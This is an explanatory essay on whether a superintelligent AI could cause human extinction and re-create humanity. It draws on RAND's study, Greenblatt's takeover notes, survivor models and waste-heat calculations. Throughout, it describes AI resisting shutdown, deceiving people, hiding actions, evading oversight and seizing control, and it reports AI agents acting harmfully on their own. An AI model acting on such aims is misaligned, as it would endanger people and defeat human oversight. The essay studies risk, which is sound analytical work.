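# Could a superintelligent AI cause human extinction, and could it re-create what it destroyed?

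## What would count as human extinction, and what would count as undoing it?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence would be the death of every human being, caused by an advanced AI system on purpose or by accident. The idea drew wide public attention in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of three top AI labs and hundreds of AI scientists signed it, according to *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

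Some people argue that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also make humans again, so extinction need not be final. Others answer that destroying is far easier than building, and that no later act could recover what died. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because "extinction" and "undoing" each have several meanings.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, not just at one such as chess. "Intelligence" here means how good something is at achieving its goals, which is PauseAI's definition, and does not imply consciousness or wisdom. No AI system met this bar in late 2026, but Reuters reported that AI had improved sharply since late 2025 (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). In July 2026, 1,171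 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

Misaligned AI is AI whose aims differ from what its developers intended. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims line by line, and they find out from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. These aims need not be hostile to people; one of PauseAI's examples is a system that wants to calculate pi. Such a system is still a worry because almost any aim gives it reason to gather resources, stay switched on and keep its aims unchanged, all of which help it achieve that aim. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Misalignment comes in degrees, and Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) considers only AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no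 other group of humans controls. If a government or a terrorist group ordered an obedient AI to kill everyone and it did, the extinction would be deliberate, but the AI would not be misaligned in Greenblatt's sense.

Takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power without human consent. Greenblatt excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. The definition also excludes futures in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. Greenblatt guesses that takeover would lead to literal extinction in about a quarter of cases. Extinction could also happen without takeover, for example if people used an AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone before any AI took over.

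### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

Literal extinction is the death of every human being. Two other outcomes are often called extinction too. In a collapse of civilization, people survive but lose their states, industries and supply chains, which they may or may not rebuild. In a loss of control, AI systems make every decision that matters and nobody can reverse this, though people may be numerous and even comfortable.

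*Extinction of the human species* adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its chances of a good future. This covers extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers and rejects the simpler proposal that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. One objection is that humanity will inevitably die out some day, so the term cannot simply mean extinction.

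News reports conflate these outcomes. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive. The difference matters here because re-creation (making new living humans, or other organisms, after the originals are gone) is a remedy only for literal extinction. Survivors of a collapse can have children, and people who have lost control need to regain it.

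Even literal extinction has competing definitions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a 2022 forecasting exercise that brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the educational site AISafety.info, explains that the tournament's organizers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Under that definition, humanity would count as extinct even if 4,000 people survived on a remote island, and their population could grow back above the threshold in a few generations without help from AI.

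Greenblatt is much stricter. Every human in the universe must be dead, within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. Humans whom the AI later simulates or makes anew do not count as survivors, if they are not really downstream of people alive today. Some of the finer print concerns what death is:

- If an AI rewrites someone's mind without informed consent, so thoroughly that an extremely different person results, Greenblatt counts that as a death.
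- Whole-brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. A person who agrees to it, or would accept it on reflection, counts as alive. A person who would not accept it counts as dead.
- If humans could have carried on but made an informed choice to cease, Greenblatt does not call that extinction.

Part of the dispute depends on how extinction is defined. If an AI killed everyone and, a century later, filled the planet with newly made humans, it would still have caused extinction on Greenblatt's terms, and the new humans would not undo it. People grown from embryos frozen before the disaster are harder to classify, because they would descend from people alive today even if nobody had been alive for decades. It is most useful to define literal extinction as no one surviving, and to leave open whether anything done later could undo it.

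### Four things "undoing" could mean

People who say that an AI could undo extinction may mean any of four results, listed here from least to most demanding.

- Some life exists again. Microbes would be enough. If the AI had killed only humans, this condition would hold from the start, because bacteria, grasses and whales would still be there. It becomes a real test only if the disaster sterilized the planet.
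- Members of our species exist again. This takes living *Homo sapiens*, with human bodies and human brains, but it does not matter who they are or what they know. A single generation of children raised by machines would qualify.
- A human society with its culture exists again. Languages, crafts, laws and religions would have to return as things people actually live by, which an archive of recordings does not achieve. This one is a matter of degree. A society might recover Spanish and lose Basque.
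- The people who died live again. This is the restoration of persons: each particular individual returns, with their own memories and character. A world of eight billion healthy strangers would not count.

Success at one level is little evidence that the next can be achieved. A laboratory that could grow a human infant from stored cells would have restored the species in the most minimal sense, but it would still have no way to give that infant a parent who remembered human life before the extinction. Bringing back the people who died, with their memories, is the most demanding level. It would also achieve most of the level before it, since those people would still speak their languages and know their trades. Only this level raises the question of whether a perfect copy of a dead person is that person.

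### The two rival claims

The symmetry claim is that any system able to destroy humanity could also re-create it. The asymmetry claim is that destroying humanity takes much less capability than re-creating it.

Let D be the least capability needed to kill everyone, and R the least needed to re-create humanity. The symmetry claim is that R ≤ D. The asymmetry claim is that R is much larger than D, so a range of systems could kill everyone but not re-create humanity. The claims cannot both be true, but both would be false if R were only slightly larger than D. Even if the asymmetry claim is true, a superintelligence might be capable enough to re-create humanity.

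R also takes a different value for each meaning of "undoing", so someone could consistently accept the symmetry claim for microbes and reject it for the dead. The notation simplifies by treating capability as one quantity. Re-creation may depend as much on which cells, records and equipment survive as on how intelligent the system is.

A proof of the symmetry claim would settle only whether a system could re-create humanity, which is a question for biology and engineering. Whether it would do so depends on the likely motives of AI systems. It might have no reason to, just as a company able to restore a wetland may never do it. Whether new people would make up for the loss of the old ones is a question for ethics. The idea that extinction is reversible is reassuring only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

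### What AI researchers say about the odds

Surveys give a rough idea of how seriously specialists take the danger, although few cover literal extinction separately. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the most recent survey in November. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favor slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy view that doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

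The best source for recent probabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a standing panel of AI experts polled in May and June 2026. The institute asked them for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
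|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of that size could leave more than seven billion people alive, so the figures are only an upper limit on the chance these experts would give to sudden extinction from AI, which may be far lower. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The gap between that and 1% by 2030 probably reflects a looser meaning of "catastrophic" more than a deep disagreement about AI.

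In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, a researcher who expected AI to rule over a thriving human population forever could have answered 90% without expecting anyone to die. In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation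 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

The survey has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that surveys of probabilities mask how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In defense of the results, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that everyone who completed the survey was asked about the issue in two different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of the four wordings used and 10% for the other. This is good evidence against the suspicion that one odd phrasing produced the number, but it doesn't help separate extinction from outcomes that resemble it.

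Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes that figure partly to a self-selected crowd. In the 2022 tournament, with its 5,000-survivor threshold, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

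Individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, but warns that "doom" in such lists can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Some recent estimates from people at AI companies are explicitly about extinction. CBS News reported one in September 2026 under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The same month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and, as The Jerusalem Post reported, called that figure "ridiculously high".

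## How hard would it be to kill every human being?

Humans live in almost every climate on Earth, and many live far from anything an attacker would strike first. A disaster could destroy every large city and every government and still leave people alive in the high Andes or on small Pacific islands. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain both how AI would bring down global institutions and what further mechanism would kill the survivors, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Evidence that AI could bring down those institutions does not show that it could also kill everyone who survived their collapse.

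### The RAND study

The most direct attempt to find such a mechanism is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published it in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

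The team tried to refute the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They took three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and looked for a way an AI could use each one to kill everybody. The collapse of society did not count. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

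Nuclear war turned out to be the method least likely to cause extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Climate modelers disagree widely about how bad the winter would be. *Extinction of the human species* cites one estimate of more than five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, and another team's prediction of much less soot and milder effects. Even five billion deaths would leave more than three billion people alive, and the review also describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly.

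The RAND team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. *Extinction of the human species* reports that natural disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Engineered disease could be worse, and the review cites experts who disagree widely about the risk. One pair of researchers called the chance of full extinction from an engineered agent extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. RAND thought the main obstacle for an AI would be reaching every community, because communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening.

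The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

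Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, for AI to kill everyone. The team had set out to show that no scenario existed in which this could happen, but they could not rule out two of the three they examined. They considered each danger mainly by itself. The Sociable reports that they acknowledged a capable adversary might combine several, in which case no single one would need to be so lethal. They also warned that a small surviving population, even a viable one, would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

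### What an AI would need

From the three scenarios the team drew four requirements, and concluded that an AI lacking any of them would fail.

- It would need the aim of causing extinction. The last survivors would be hard to reach, and Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.
- It would need control of key physical systems, such as the means of launching weapons or the plants that make chemicals.
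- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- It would need to carry on without people. AI runs on power plants and data centers that human workers maintain. If most of those workers died, the AI would probably go down with them, before it had dealt with the communities that were still holding out.

These four hurdles are clearly not independent, so we can't estimate the chance of an AI clearing all of them by multiplying the separate chances. If they were independent, a 10% chance of clearing each would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of clearing all four. But an AI that ran its own power plants and robot factories would already control important physical systems, could manage without human maintainers, and would need much less human help. Progress in robotics and decisions to let AI run things might therefore meet three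 of the four requirements at about the same time. The fourth, the aim of causing extinction, depends on the system's goals rather than its capabilities.

AI did not meet the requirements in 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also described recent cases of AI agents acting harmfully on their own, so these limits may not last. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

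### Counting the survivors

The size of the human population makes it hard to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive, roughly the population of San Francisco.

To get below 5,000 survivors, which is where the 2022 forecasting tournament drew the line for extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill this share of humanity:

1 − (5,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000) ≈ 99.99994%

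| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 4,900 |
| 99.9999999% | about 8 |

Raising the death toll from 99% to 99.9% of humanity would require killing nine-tenths of the survivors, and so would each additional nine. The later nines involve very few people but would probably be the hardest to reach, because the remaining survivors would be the most remote, the most cautious or the best protected.

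The survivors' prospects also depend on where they are, which the table leaves out. Suppose they are random individuals who happen to be immune to a disease. At a death rate of 99.99%, a city of a million people would have a hundred survivors, and a town of ten thousand would have one. At 99.99994%, a metropolis of ten million would have about six, who might never find each other. If the 4,900 survivors were instead the whole populations of a few islands that the disease never reached, their prospects would be far better at the same death rate, because they would still have their families, boats and gardens.

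### How few people could start again?

Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Biologists call a number like this a minimum viable population. The classic definition, quoted in *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, is the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite natural catastrophes, inbreeding and bad luck. This standard is strict, and a population somewhat below the minimum might still have a 90% chance of lasting that long.

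A common rule of thumb is the 50/500 rule, under which a species needs an effective population of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Effective population is a genetic measure, usually much smaller than the headcount because some individuals never breed and others have many more offspring than average. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of about one to ten across 102 species, so an effective population of 500 means roughly 5,000 animals. The paper also cites estimates of the minimum viable population for 102 vertebrate populations, with a median of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316. Vermeer's "few thousand" is about right by this standard, or slightly low.

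Estimates of how many people a population needs to survive vary. *World ships* (2020), a paper on how many people an interstellar ship would have to carry, traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how people live. Moore, a researcher, stresses that small human groups have usually survived well because they could move to new land when disaster struck. Smith, another researcher, has in mind a sealed population with all its resources on board, which has to be larger because a catastrophe will eventually hit it and it has nowhere to go. The survivors of a single catastrophe on Earth would be in Moore's situation, with most of a planet to themselves, but if something continued to hunt them or hem them in, their situation would be closer to Smith's.

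Inbreeding alone would probably not wipe out a group of a few hundred people. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulated Neanderthal populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 members, using estimates of the harm inbreeding does in modern humans. When the simulations included only inbreeding and chance, virtually all the populations survived, and only those that started with 50 members risked extinction. The paper argues that inbreeding and chance, combined with Allee effects, might have been enough to end the Neanderthals. Allee effects are the difficulties animals face when there are few others around to mate or cooperate with, and survivors scattered one to a town would face them in an extreme form.

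Other species also provide good evidence. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, identified every bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950, and could assess the outcome for 141 of them. By 2025, 39 were extinct, 69 still numbered fewer than 100, and 33 had recovered to 100 or more. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds. The Hainan gibbon, the world's rarest primate, was down to perhaps seven to ten animals in 1978. *Assessing the information‐content of messy data to reconstruct population recovery dynamics* modeled that bottleneck and found that the population had at least a 96% chance of surviving the following decade.

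Whether a species recovered depended mostly on whether people intervened. Of the 51 species that conservationists helped directly, for example by removing predators or breeding animals in captivity, 61% recovered to at least 100 individuals, compared with 2% of the 90 that got no direct help. People tried to remove the cause of the decline for 37 species, and only two of those died out. In both cases, the attempt had not meaningfully worked. Smith and colleagues found no convincing case of a species that went extinct purely because its population had become small, after the original threat was gone.

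This is an observational study, and conservationists may have chosen the easier cases. Human survivors would also have no outside helpers, although they could do for themselves much of what conservationists do for kestrels, such as storing food and building shelter. Still, the pattern suggests that the size of the surviving group matters less than whether whatever nearly killed it has stopped.

### Did RAND ask the wrong question?

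The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, published a reply to the RAND study a month later. It praised the team for studying what AI could do rather than what it might want, but rejected the conclusion on two grounds.

The first criticism is that the team looked at only three methods and gave no reason why a superintelligence would restrict itself to them. This is a fair objection to any confident verdict that AI could not kill everyone, but it is a weak argument that AI could, because it includes no example of another method.

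The second, more fundamental objection is that the study measured the difficulty of killing everyone in one campaign, when an AI would only have to gain control first and, once that control was secure, could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely take power by killing everybody. They show enough force to make resistance seem pointless. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million.

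Some of those means would involve no killing. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculated that if society collapsed and no more children were born, the last humans could die around 2089. Zero births is an extreme assumption, but under it humanity could disappear within a single lifetime without a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Defenders of the study point out that loss of control does not make any weapon deadlier, so critics who raise it have switched from asking whether AI can kill everyone to asking whether it can take over. RAND kept the study's scope narrow on purpose and covers the second question elsewhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), also from RAND, deals with cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. Defenders add that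 even an all-powerful AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics who think RAND missed one should describe it.

The point about weapons is true, but it doesn't support the study's conclusion, because the Observatory's argument relies on more time and more attempts, not deadlier weapons. A ruler can also order some of its subjects to act against others, or control their food. Supporters of the reply cite historical genocides as proof that a ruler can easily kill the population it governs, though in most genocides some of the intended victims survived.

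The Rotterdam example has a weakness that neither side dwells on. The Dutch government could surrender on behalf of people who obeyed it, but no government can do that for an uncontacted tribe or a family hiding in the mountains. In RAND's analysis, these are the people who make extinction difficult. Taking over the world's institutions would be much easier for an AI than killing everyone, but it would not automatically put the last few thousand people within reach.

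The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. RAND's fourth requirement is that the AI can keep operating after society collapses, because it would have to go after isolated groups of survivors. An AI that can do this already has most of what it needs for the lasting power that the Observatory has in mind. The two sides differ mainly over how hard it is to reach that position and how much time the AI would then have. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that avoiding extinction over a fixed period is different from avoiding it forever, and that a probability of either means little without a stated period.

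### One catastrophe, or a hundred years

A simple model shows how much the period matters. Suppose a catastrophe has killed everyone except the members of 1,000 isolated groups, and that each group has a 1% chance of living through it. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that every group dies is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

On average, ten groups survive. This puts a number on RAND's intuition that humanity is very likely to survive even if each group is very unlikely to, because only one group has to survive and be large enough to start again.

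The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With 100 groups instead of 1,000, the chance that all of them die rises from 0.004% to 37%. It depends even more on whether each group's survival is independent of the others'. If each group still has a 1% chance of surviving, but whatever kills one kills them all, as a change in the whole planet's atmosphere might, the chance of extinction is 99%. Even a 5% chance that the catastrophe reaches every refuge on Earth makes the chance of extinction at least 5%, however many groups there are.

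Real refuges are only partly independent. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which parts of the world would best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other global disasters, found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food helped most often. Because different places withstand different disasters, somewhere is likely to be safe if only one strikes. This variety offers less protection against an intelligent attacker, who could combine disasters so that each one hits the places the others miss.

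Now replace the single catastrophe with an adversary that never goes away. Each of the 1,000 groups has a 90% chance of surviving any given year, which is far better than the 1% chance in the first model. After a century, the share of groups that remain is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003, or about 0.003%.

| Years elapsed | Groups remaining, on average | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | almost 100% |
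| 50 | 5 | 99% |
| 75 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3% |

The Observatory argues that humanity would look safe for the first 50 years but would almost certainly be extinct by year 100. Even if each group had a 99% chance of surviving each year, extinction would be almost certain within about a thousand years. An adversary with unlimited time therefore needs much less destructive power than one that has to kill everyone at once.

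This result also depends on fragile assumptions, including that survivors never form new groups. If 10% of groups were destroyed each year, the number of remaining groups would have to grow by about 11% a year to keep the total steady. Human populations have rarely grown by more than 3% or 4% a year through births, so they could not keep up, but they could replace their losses if an adversary destroyed only 2% of groups each year.

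Another assumption is that every group is equally easy to destroy. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are so well hidden that each has a 99% chance of surviving each year instead of 90%. After a century, between three and four of those ten remain on average, and the chance that humanity is still alive rises from 3% to 99%. The average group's odds are therefore a poor guide to humanity's odds when a few groups are much safer than the rest. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the model can't be used to work out which are realistic.

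Lastly, the model assumes that the pressure continues for a hundred years. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted this, arguing that an AI in control of the world might not bother with remote communities that posed no threat to it. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* responds that an AI with uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, and that its factories, power plants and waste heat would eventually change the environment everywhere. Every group's chances of survival would then fall together, year after year, and the hidden valleys that save the species in the previous example would stop being safe, even if the AI never looked for the people there or knew they existed.

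## Could it happen by accident?

Researchers disagree about whether AI could kill everyone without anyone intending it. Vermeer, describing RAND's study in Scientific American, wrote that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be immensely hard to carry out. Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, considers unintended extinction the most likely kind, and expects a roughly 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial expansion, the very fast growth of AI-run factories, mines and power plants. About 4 points come from AIs that actively want to kill people, and most of the rest comes from killing during the takeover itself. Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

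Vermeer and Greenblatt start from different situations. In the RAND report, Vermeer assumes a world much like today's, where governments and ordinary people could still put obstacles in an AI's way. An AI is unlikely to get past them all by mistake. Greenblatt starts after a takeover, when no one can stop the AI from building whatever it likes. Extinction would then follow, even without a plan, if industry kept growing and the AI didn't care enough about people to make room for them.

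### What counts as an accident

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five categories. The killing may be unintentional, or it may be intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one listed here. The taxonomy leaves out extinction through falling births.

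Their "intentional" is broader than it sounds. If someone meant to kill only some people, and almost everyone died as a result, Critch and Tsimerman count the whole event as intentional. They borrow this rule from the law of homicide, where it is called transferred intent: a murderer whose bomb also kills the neighbors has murdered the neighbors too. The rule makes sense for assigning blame, but it puts some events in which nobody wanted humanity to end into the intentional categories. The paper tells one story for each category:

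| Story | Critch and Tsimerman's category | Did anyone aim at extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine economy displaces farming, and people starve | Unintentional | No |
| Automated border defenses escalate into a world war | Intentional, by states | No |
| A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip | Intentional, by an institution | No |
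| Terrorists rehearse killing everyone in simulated worlds, then do it | Intentional, by individuals | Yes |
| AIs that run the world harvest living things, including humans, for materials and fuel | Intentional, by AI | Unclear, since the AIs wanted the materials |

If accidental extinction means extinction that nobody aimed at, the first three stories are accidents, or would be if they killed everyone. The last is a borderline case. When AIs take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, Greenblatt treats the human deaths as a byproduct of industrial expansion, while Critch and Tsimerman see an intent to kill.

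Their story of unintentional extinction begins with AI handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots then become common assistants, and many people think of them as friends. Courts and legislatures grant some robots legal rights, partly because developers have trained many of them to argue for their own sentience. By 2030, robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, and soon they do almost every job better than people can. They become most of the world's consumers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to humans rises in places because it doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they are outnumbered and have no economic or political power. Machines kill the ones who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve within a few years.

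The robots gain power through wages, trade and elections rather than by seizing it, so this isn't a takeover in Greenblatt's sense. It could therefore happen even if no AI ever deceived its developers. The killing of violent protesters is intentional, but the mass starvation doesn't result from it, so the story still counts as unintentional.

The story does not fully explain how humans would go extinct. Critch and Tsimerman write that "most remaining humans" die. The few people who still own robots could presumably go on buying food, and a family growing yams on land the machines don't use would not depend on the market. To kill these people without targeting them, the machine economy would have to make the whole planet unlivable.

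### Side effects of industrial expansion

A large enough industry could cause human extinction as a side effect. Humans need breathable air, clean water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines need none of these. An AI might know that its factories would destroy these conditions and build them anyway, much as a power company accepts that filling a reservoir will drown the insects in the valley. Greenblatt's examples include boiling the oceans, which follows from fairly simple physics if energy use keeps growing.

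Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, so our waste heat is now roughly one six-thousandth of the heat from the sun. Greenhouse gases currently warm the planet far more than waste heat does.

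That changes if energy use keeps doubling. Nine doublings multiply it by 512 and ten by 1,024, so somewhere between nine and ten bring waste heat to a tenth of absorbed sunlight. The resulting warming follows from the law that a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To shed 10% more heat, Earth's temperature has to rise by a factor of

(1 + 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 1.024, or 2.4%.

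Earth radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so a 2.4% rise is about 6 °C. The surface is warmer, at 288 kelvin (15 °C), because the atmosphere traps heat. If the atmosphere keeps trapping heat in the same proportion, the surface warms by about 7 °C. If waste heat equaled absorbed sunlight, both temperatures in kelvin would be multiplied by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The radiating temperature would rise by about 48 °C and the surface by about 54 °C.

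*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses the surface version of this calculation and compares the result with three thresholds from earlier research. The table adds how long energy use would take to reach each threshold if it grew by 2.14% or 15% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith give the first rate for world energy use between 1964 and 2024, and the second for the recent growth of AI's electricity demand.

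| Surface warming | What could happen | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 2.14% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses worldwide | 9% | 9 | about 290 | about 42 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for humans and other placental mammals | 18% | 10 | about 330 | about 47 |
| 42 °C | The planet loses much of its liquid water | 72% | 12 | about 390 | about 56 |

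Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at 15% annual growth, the faster of their rates, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. That rate is a big extrapolation, because AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They also expect energy prices and better efficiency to slow AI's growth. An AI that controlled the world's industry might expand it more slowly or much faster. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would pass all three thresholds within about 12 years.

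Exponential growth also gives little warning. Five doublings before the 6 °C threshold, waste heat would be warming the surface by only about 0.2 °C, which people could easily miss against the warming from greenhouse gases. At 15% a year, those five doublings take 23 years, and one more would bring the warming to 12 °C.

The calculation leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore expect real warming to be greater. When they tested their formula on an earlier projection of heat from industry in the United States and Western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

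The amount of warming also depends on the energy source. Fusion and fission add all their heat to the planet. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. According to Balbi and Lingam, panels warm the planet mainly by absorbing light that it would otherwise have reflected. By their formula, covering the entire Earth with perfectly black panels would warm the surface by about 27 °C. That would leave no room for farms, so people would starve long before the heat killed them. An AI could also move its industry into space, where the heat wouldn't affect Earth. It might do so because computers need cooling, or it might stay and tolerate a climate that people couldn't survive.

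Greenhouse gases, like heat, are a side effect of industry that reaches the whole planet. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of the potent ones in RAND's climate scenario would be lethal, which is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. In that scenario, an AI hides the production from international monitors and releases the gases on purpose. But chip factories and electrical equipment already use small amounts of such gases. In the situation Greenblatt considers, an industry thousands of times larger, with no one enforcing limits, might leak a lethal amount by accident.

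In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, Levin doubts that people would die this passively. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions would die as collateral damage only if the AI cared just enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to mind killing them afterward, which Levin thinks is unlikely.

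This is a good reason to doubt that all the deaths would be accidental, but it doesn't imply that fewer people would die. Levin expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The argument also applies best when a fast expansion threatens people who can still fight. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people lose their jobs, votes and money first, and resistance is hopeless by the time they lose their food. An AI that had disarmed humanity for another reason, such as avoiding a war, would face no threat either.

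### Blunders

An AI could also kill people by mistake, without foreseeing the result. Levin argues that many analyses wrongly assume a rogue superintelligence would be perfectly rational. Levin writes that current systems that defy humans have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona, and that the first systems able to take over may have similar faults. Levin imagines an AI running a physics experiment whose results overturn its understanding of the world, leading it to try to kill everyone, even at great harm to itself. Even if the experiment was a mistake, the AI then kills deliberately, so the example is better evidence that a powerful AI could be erratic than that it could destroy humanity by mistake.

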